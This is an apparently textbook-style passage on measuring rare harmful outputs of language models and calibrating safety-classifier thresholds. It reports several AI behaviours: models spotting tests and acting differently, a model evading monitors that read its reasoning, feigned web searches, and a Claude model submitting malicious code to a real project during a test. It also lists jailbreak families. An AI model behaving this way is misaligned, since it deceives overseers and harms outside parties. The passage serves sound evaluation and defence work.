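A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a request thousands of times and then fulfil it. Testing more prompts won't reveal this if each prompt gets only one answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to five small open models. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

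These pairs of figures somewhat overstate the effect of repetition. The model always picked the most likely next word for the single answer, but sampled randomly for the 10,000 answers. The judge's mistakes also matter much more with so many answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible, so some of the 74.0% may be such errors.

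Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, and drew answers from the copy. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the copy. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is

$$\hat{p}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_j\mid x)}{q(y_j\mid x)}\,h(x,y_j),$$

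where *p* is the original model, *q* is the copy, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer. Here the weights are exact, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. That is the main advantage of reweighting answers instead of prompts. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack.

The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The comparison is less informative for the rarest failures, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer.

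The estimated failure rate for one prompt is a poor predictor of the rate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst rewording. Even if the probability were zero for the other 24 rewordings, the average over all 25 would be 0.018, which is 90 times the original figure. So even precise estimates for every test prompt can give the wrong rate when users phrase the same requests in their own words.

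### Other estimators for rare failures

An altered model may not fail in all the ways the original does. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) encountered this problem when they measured faults in computer code for *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, a developer has trained a model to compare secret tokens safely, and the failure is a comparison whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two sets of 2,000 samples, one from the model before training and one from after, usually contained no failures, so comparing them couldn't show whether the training had helped.

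One method samples from an artificial model in which the failure is common, then estimates the original rate both by reweighting the samples and by extrapolating the trend in the failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method worked down to rates of about one in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure takes only one form. For longer functions, which can fail in several ways, the artificial model didn't always produce every kind of failure, and reweighting was sometimes far off. Extrapolation avoided these large errors, but it depends on the trend staying roughly straight beyond the measured range.

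*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no altered model. The method draws many answers from the original model at once and pauses partway through. It then groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies some from the likelier groups, and drops some from the others. The copies share their group's weight, which keeps the estimate correct.

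Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The program might run 50 continuations from those two and 50 from the other 98. The first 50 share a weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of them end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, and that bad grouping only makes it noisier. Testers can also reuse the samples if they change their definition of failure, whereas an altered model built around the old definition may rarely produce the new kind of failure. However, the 50 answers in the example all continue from one of two beginnings, so they contain less information than 50 separate answers would.

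### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a test

All three methods estimate the failure rate on prompts that the testers already have. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how likely the worst prompts would be to produce harmful output in a deployment hundreds of times larger than the test. They estimated this probability for each test prompt and looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of prompts. In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

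For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third twice more, it reaches about 1.8, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should have a chance of about 1.7%. A developer could forecast this failure from a test that produced no harmful outputs.

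Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. One source of error is that each forecast relies on only the ten highest probabilities in the test, which vary by chance.

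The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This held in the experiments because Jones and colleagues generated all prompts for a substance in the same way and then split them into test and deployment sets. Real attackers would write different prompts, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often than any trend in the old ones would predict. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a beta test could partly fix this, but not if usage changes over time.

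Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own probability estimates, and these were also accurate. They put 30% of the reworded requests in the test set and 70% in the deployment set. If they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, most of the original requests would appear in both sets in different words, which would make forecasting easier than it is for new requests.

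### Tests built from real conversations

A developer with access to real conversations can avoid much of the reweighting by testing on them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) announced a method for this, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it works. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies to test the forecast.

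Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, their method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests use deliberately difficult prompts, which produced failure rates up to 300 times its estimates for ordinary traffic, and cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, predictions from the older tests were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for the new method. The comparison suggests that difficult prompts are also a poor guide to whether a new model will do better or worse in ordinary use.

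The method was less impressive when compared with simply predicting no change from the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, the new method was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. The forecasts are still useful, because developers don't know in advance which rates will change and probably care most about the ones that do. But the high correlation between forecasts and results (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) is weaker evidence than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so repeating the old rates could also produce a high correlation.

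The forecast that was 21 times too low was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. This test would have reproduced the real rate if the only problem had been that users' conversations changed after release. The result was still far off, so most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. In the probabilistic threat model's terms, the testers drew prompts from roughly the right distribution but ran them under the wrong conditions.

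Conditions are even harder to reproduce for agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When a third model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it at first chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the imitating model got access to the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a forecast based on OpenAI employees' coding sessions.

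The sample for the ChatGPT forecasts also leaves out a good deal of real use. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They also point out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. For such failures they suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, which is importance sampling again.

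Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can try the same method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave more. But WildChat users were talking to older ChatGPT models, so these conversations may be less useful for forecasting how people will use another company's model.

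### When the model recognises the test

All these conversions assume that a model responds to an input the same way in tests as in use, but a model that can tell the two apart may not. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each conventional test as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

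Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the inputs it classifies as tests and 5% of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 99% of test inputs and 5% of real inputs as tests, it will fail on about 0.15% of inputs in testing and 4.8% in use. Reweighting can't remove this 32-fold gap, because the weights correct only for how common each input is, and the model answers the same request differently depending on signs that appear only in tests. In importance sampling terms, the test doesn't cover the inputs that the model classifies as real.

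A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use. For replayed conversations, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on all three measures of awareness that Williams and colleagues tried. Even if the hypothetical model classified 14% of replayed conversations as tests, it would fail on 4.3% of them, close to the true 4.8%.

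*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes agent test runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. But realism may not be enough if a model misbehaves only in rare circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's current tests could miss this.

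Newer models may be making the problem worse. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's November 2026 system card for those models reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators could discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested, but this works only if the model's written reasoning reveals what it has noticed.

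Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is in real use, if it behaves recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at a cybersecurity test in July 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the attack rate. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, although it may not have believed what it was told.

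In the same replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether they became safer or better at recognising tests. One way to find out is to watch what models do after release. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on all tool-using work in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra. This monitoring can catch misbehaviour in real use, but only once people are already using the model.

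## How does the assumed share of harmful inputs set a classifier's threshold?

The rarer harmful inputs are, the more suspicious an input should look before a classifier flags it. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages and flags every message that scores above 0.5. In a service where one message in a thousand is harmful, that cutoff is best only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The developers may never have considered that ratio, but anyone can calculate it from the cutoff and the shares of harmful messages in the training data and in the service.

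### The best cutoff

Write π for the prevalence, the share of inputs in use that are harmful. (Earlier, π stood for a policy.) The *likelihood ratio*, *L*(*x*), is how many times as likely a harmful input is to look like *x* as a harmless one is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* is harmful are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=L(x)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Let *c*_F be the cost of a false alarm and *c*_M the cost of a miss. Flagging *x* has an expected cost of *c*_F × *P*(harmless | *x*), and letting it through has an expected cost of *c*_M × *P*(harmful | *x*). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

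$$L(x)>\frac{c_F}{c_M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and 1% of inputs are harmful, the classifier should flag inputs with a likelihood ratio above about 5. If only 0.1% are harmful, the threshold rises to about 50.

Developers usually see a score between 0 and 1 rather than a likelihood ratio, and they tend to read it as the probability of harm. Even when that reading is accurate, it holds only for the mix of classes in the training data. To correct a score *s* for a new mix, they multiply its odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. With π₀ as the harmful share in training, the corrected score *s*′ satisfies

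$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is harmful. If the training classes were equal in size, the prior odds in training were 1. If one message in a thousand is harmful in use, the prior odds in use are 1/999. The corrected odds are 9/999, so the message has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful.

### The cost ratio behind a cutoff

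Together, the two formulas give the cost ratio that would make a cutoff *t* the best choice:

$$\frac{c_M}{c_F}=\frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The table applies this to a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs. Its last column is for a detector that catches 90% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Harmful share in use | Chance of harm at a score of 0.9 | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, implied by a cutoff of 0.5 | Share of flags that are correct |
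| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A ratio of 999 would be hard to defend for a spam filter, but it may be too low for requests that could help someone build a biological weapon. Calculating the ratio makes the tradeoff behind a default cutoff explicit, so people can debate it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a team that would accept at most 20 false alarms to prevent one miss should use a cutoff of 0.98.

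Using one cutoff for several kinds of harm gives misses more weight, relative to false alarms, in the rarer categories. If the training classes are equal in size, a cutoff of 0.5 gives a miss in a category with 0.01% prevalence about 100 times the weight of a miss in a category with 1% prevalence. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adjusts test scores for prevalence by multiplying each category's failure rate by how common the category is in WildChat, and concludes that even rough prevalence figures can change how the scores are interpreted.

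A team can also estimate the ratio without knowing the training mix. The implied ratio is the number of harmless inputs for each harmful one among inputs that score at the cutoff. If reviewers label 600 inputs with scores close to the cutoff and find three harmful ones, the cutoff implies that a miss is about as bad as 200 false alarms. With only three harmful inputs, this estimate is rough, and the true ratio could easily be 100 or 500.

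Labelling is particularly useful when the scores aren't reliable probabilities. When harm is rare, the best cutoff is near the top of the scale, where a small error in the score makes a large difference to the odds. Some classifiers also give too few distinct scores in that range. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers across the whole collection, with nothing between 0.95 and 1, so cutoffs of 0.96 and 0.999 would flag the same emails. A prompted model also has no known training mix for this task, so the correction has no starting point.

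### What reviewers see

Suppose the detector in the table's last column screens a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 900 of the harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones. About 8% of the flags are correct, so reviewers read about 11 harmless messages for every harmful one.

This average understates how bad the cutoff implies a miss is, relative to a false alarm, because messages that barely pass the cutoff are less likely to be harmful than those far above it. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at this cutoff is about 6.6, and only about one in 150 messages right at the cutoff is harmful. The cutoff therefore implies that a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than the 11 times that the average suggests.

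Testing a classifier on balanced data hides how many of its flags will be wrong when harmful inputs are rare. Bista and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on emails of which 54% were phishing or spam. On a test set with about the same mix, 99% of its flags were correct. When they reduced the share of phishing and spam to 2%, only 71% of its flags were correct, even though the detection and false-positive rates were the same. Changing the threshold lowered the false-positive rate by about a quarter of a percentage point and raised the share of correct flags to 78%.

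A test set with mostly harmful prompts makes a classifier's blocks look even more accurate. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports results for Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. Of the prompts it blocked, 99.3% were harmful, but a filter that blocked everything would have scored 90.6% on the same set. Llama Guard 3 caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts and blocked 4.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 0.1% of prompts were harmful, only about 1.5% of its blocks would be correct. The real figure could be higher if everyday prompts look less harmful than the harmless ones in the test.

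### How developers weigh the two errors

Google DeepMind has published both its training mix and its weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the detectors Google now runs on Gemini. The paper's breakdown of the training data lists 1,969 attack prompts and 1,206 harmless ones, so 62% are attacks. The true share may be lower, because training also included harmless security questions that the breakdown doesn't list. With a 62% share of attacks, a cutoff of 0.5 would imply a cost ratio of about 1,600 at a prevalence of 0.1%.

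Kramár and colleagues didn't use 0.5. They chose the cutoff that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on separate data, with a weight of 50 on the false-positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate for attacks. The training mix then drops out of the calculation, and the assumed prevalence enters through the weights. Misses can occur only on harmful inputs and false alarms only on harmless ones, so the implied cost ratio is

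$$\frac{c_M}{c_F}=\frac{5}{50}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The weights make one missed attack count as much as about 100 false alarms if 0.1% of requests are attacks, but only about 10 if 1% are. The same weights therefore imply different trade-offs between misses and false alarms in services with different attack rates.

They had first tried a weight of 1 on misses and found that the detectors missed too much. For the detector they selected for further experiments, raising the weight to 5 cut the miss rate on plain attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. It also raised the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the share of correct flags would fall from about 28% to 12%. (The weights also determined which of 100 training runs they kept, so the two versions may be different networks.)

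Anthropic describes its choice with diagrams rather than numbers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". Fable 5's margin was larger than any earlier model's. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin because the model is more capable in cybersecurity. This follows the cost formula, since a miss does more damage when the model can do more for an attacker, so the best cutoff is lower.

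The threshold should also depend on how much a false alarm harms the user. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. A slightly worse answer harms a user less than no answer, which is another reason for a lower threshold.

At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The update did more than raise a cutoff, since Anthropic also rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. A classifier that better separates harmful questions from harmless ones can raise fewer false alarms even if nobody changes their view of how harmful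 a miss would be.

### Estimating prevalence from unlabelled traffic

To use the formula, a team needs a value for π. It could label a random sample of traffic, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 inputs would contain only about ten harmful ones. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate prevalence from a classifier's output on unlabelled inputs.

The simplest way to estimate the prevalence is to use the formula that corrects a red-team rate for a judge's mistakes. The share of inputs that the classifier flags replaces the measured success rate, and the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates replace the judge's. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses every score instead of only the flags. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the steps. The method starts with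 the training prevalence as its estimate. It corrects every score for the current estimate, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages gives every message a score of either 0.9 or 0.1, and 10.8% of messages in use score 0.9. The program first estimates that 18.6% of messages in use are harmful, then 9.5%, then 6.3%. The estimates settle at 1%, which is correct if the scores were accurate probabilities in training.

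If they weren't, the answer can be wrong. The 2019 paper found that temperature scaling, a popular method for making scores more accurate, left the average score systematically different from the true class shares. Correcting this bias first improves the estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes experiments in which the combination did better than retraining the classifier with new weights. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier has to be reasonably accurate, a condition that later work rarely mentions.

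When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can cause a large error in the estimated prevalence. Suppose the detector with 90% detection and an assumed 1% false-positive rate is used in a service where 0.1% of messages are harmful. If its false-positive rate is really 1.1%, the simple formula gives a prevalence of 0.21%, more than twice the true value, and if the rate is really 0.9%, the formula gives an estimate slightly below zero.

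### When attackers and users adapt

These methods all assume *label shift*, which means that the shares of harmful and harmless inputs may change but each class looks the same in use as in training. Attackers have a strong incentive to break this assumption. The detector that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of plain attacks but 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. If every attacker switched to the rewritten kind, the methods would estimate a true prevalence of 0.1% as about 0.06%. A lower prevalence justifies a higher cutoff, so a team that followed the formula would make its detector less strict when attackers had become better at evading it.

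The mix of harmless inputs can change too. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on this design, flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one exam set and 26% in a harder, graduate-level set. If many chemistry students started using the service before their exams, the estimated share of harmful inputs could rise without any increase in weapons requests.

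The filter also affects what people send. An attacker who is blocked may send 20 variations of the same prompt, which raises the share of harmful inputs although there is still only one attacker. A harmless user may reword a question to avoid alarming terms, or stop asking about the subject. Partly for this reason, Anthropic initially hid one group of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be robust, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and raise few false alarms. It then made the safeguards visible and apologised for hiding them.

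A team can reduce these problems by regularly labelling a small random sample of inputs, including unflagged ones. The sample may contain too few harmful inputs to estimate their prevalence precisely, but it can reveal new kinds of attack that the classifier scores as harmless.

### Flag rates in production

A published flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, but it still puts a limit on the prevalence of harmful inputs. In December 2025, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) ran Anthropic's newer classifiers on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which recorded the classifiers' decisions without blocking anything. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests.

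If the classifiers catch 90% of the harmful requests they target, those requests can't make up more than about 0.056% of traffic, even if every flag was correct. The true share may be far lower, since the classifiers target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If it were 0.001%, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. The 0.056% limit doesn't hold if the classifiers miss most real attacks.

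Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system. However, their own version of the older design had a production rate of 0.073%, and two intermediate designs had rates of about 0.04%. The final system therefore flags slightly more than the intermediate designs, and much of the drop from 0.38% probably has causes other than the design, such as different traffic or thresholds.

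The prevalence of harmful requests differs between the system's two stages. The first classifier uses little compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second that uses more. If the first sends on nearly all the harmful requests, they are about 18 times as common in the second stage as in the original traffic, so a prevalence of 0.01% becomes about 0.18%. Developers who set the second cutoff using the original prevalence would make it too lenient. Those who use the higher prevalence could still count the same evidence twice, because both classifiers may react to the same features of a request.

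For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the per-request rate of 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. If a session had 100 requests, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 4.9% of sessions would contain at least one flag. Fable 5's real rate per request is probably different from 0.05%, because flags tend to cluster in sessions about sensitive subjects and its safeguards cover more subjects.

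The average is also a poor guide to how often a particular user will be blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when the testers counted blocked questions as failures. The safeguards must have blocked roughly 40% of the questions, so a scientist who asks similar questions would see far more blocks than the 5% figure suggests.

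## Does a threshold keep its false-alarm rate on real traffic?

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only if the harmless inputs used to set it resemble the harmless inputs in real traffic, and often they don't. In tests of five jailbreak detectors on four language models, developers following the usual procedure would have expected to flag 5% of harmless prompts. But in 15 of the 20 detector-model combinations, the detector flagged more than 10% of the harmless prompts from one group of real users.

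### Setting a cutoff without the prevalence

Many developers don't calculate a cutoff from costs and prevalence. They instead take the score that only 5% or 1% of a harmless calibration set exceeds:

$$\tau=\text{the }(1-\alpha)\text{ quantile of }\{s(x):x\in C\},$$

where *C* is the calibration set, *s* is the detector's score and α is the false-positive budget. Prevalence plays no part in this formula, and attackers can't change the cutoff unless their prompts get into *C*. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, argues that this suits security work, where attacks change quickly and harmless inputs change comparatively slowly. On held-out data from a single split, Berlin's version of the method missed its targets by at most 2.3% in relative terms, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. A 1% target would therefore have given between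 about 0.98% and 1.02%.

Harder harmless examples raise the cutoff and make the check laxer, and even two collections of real conversations can differ in difficulty. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are both large collections that a developer could defend as realistic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors with cutoffs set to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless LMSYS prompts. Cutoffs set to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones.

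### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether detector cutoffs carry over from a curated collection to real users. Four of their five detectors use a language model's internal activity. MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect checks for internal signs of refusal, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable stretches of the text are. They ran all five on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B.

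The attacks came from twelve families of published jailbreaks, which include translating a request into Zulu, rewording it persuasively, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, and adding a specially chosen string of characters. The harmless prompts came from Dolly, the curated collection of instructions, and from two collections from real users, ToxicChat and WildChat. The researchers set each cutoff on 200 Dolly prompts, allowing a 5% false-alarm rate, then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from each real-user collection.

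MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

Chance error in a cutoff based on 200 prompts would rarely push the measured rate above about 9%, but most combinations were higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave fewer false alarms than calibrating it on Dolly. MTK and the linear probe both use Dolly as reference data, which may partly explain why Dolly prompts score so low. It can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded the budget on every model.

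Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought false alarms back to roughly 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The table gives the linear probe's results, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly cutoff | Attacks caught, Dolly cutoff | Attacks caught, ToxicChat cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
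| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

So the probe's 95.4% detection rate on Llama 2 comes with false alarms on a fifth of real users' harmless prompts. By contrast, recalibration raised HiddenDetect's detection rate on Mistral from 3.7% to 9.4%, because its Dolly cutoff had been too high for ToxicChat, where it flagged only 2.6% of harmless prompts.

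Detection was much worse than average for some attack families. A common summary of a detector's performance is its AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA attacks, which combine a template with an optimised suffix. Yet it caught only 11.4% of them at the recalibrated cutoff, because most scored just below it. Lowering the cutoff raised detection to 100% while increasing the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, or 11 more false alarms among the 500 harmless test prompts. Detection of this family is therefore sensitive to small chance differences in the calibration sample.

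At an allowed false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Windowed perplexity did poorly on most attack families but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, probably because SAA suffixes are such unusual text.

### Changing the reference examples

MTK's scores depend on 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the language model, MTK finds the *k* harmless references closest to the new prompt. If *mⱼ* malicious references are closer than the *j*-th of these, the layer's value is

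$$r=\frac{k+1}{2}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_j,$$

which is the average rank of those *k* harmless references. Suppose *k* is 3 and the nearest references are, in order, harmless, malicious, harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless. The harmless ones rank first, third and sixth, so *r* is about 3.33. MTK flags prompts whose values across the layers look unlike those of harmless prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. They then reset the cutoff to meet the same 5% limit.

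| Model | SAA caught, original references | SAA caught, SAA-like references | Other eleven families, original references | Other eleven families, SAA-like references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Replacing the same 200 references with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection on Llama 3 at 0.2%, so the SAA-like examples caused the jump to 100%. They also seem to have caused the lower detection of other attack families on Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. On Llama 2, the ordinary prompts lowered detection of the other families as much as the SAA-like examples did. Adding examples of an attack that a detector misses can make the detector worse, as on Mistral, where detection of SAA and of everything else fell.

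Random choices can matter just as much. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference set on Mistral, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran MTK with about 50 random seeds per model. The seed in the released code had the highest average AUROC for three models and the second highest for the fourth, so a typical seed would probably do worse. They don't speculate about how the developers chose the released seeds.

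The four language models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The attacks were fixed and public, and attackers who adapt to a detector would probably do better. ToxicChat and WildChat also only approximate a particular company's traffic. Still, newer models have the problem too. Kramár and colleagues, who worked with Gemini, concluded that it remains difficult to make either probes or classifiers built on language models robust to changes in the data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports false-alarm rates on harmless records that ranged from 0.21% to 3.61% across sources in one configuration and from 2.48% to 19.3% in another.

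### When harmless tasks look suspicious

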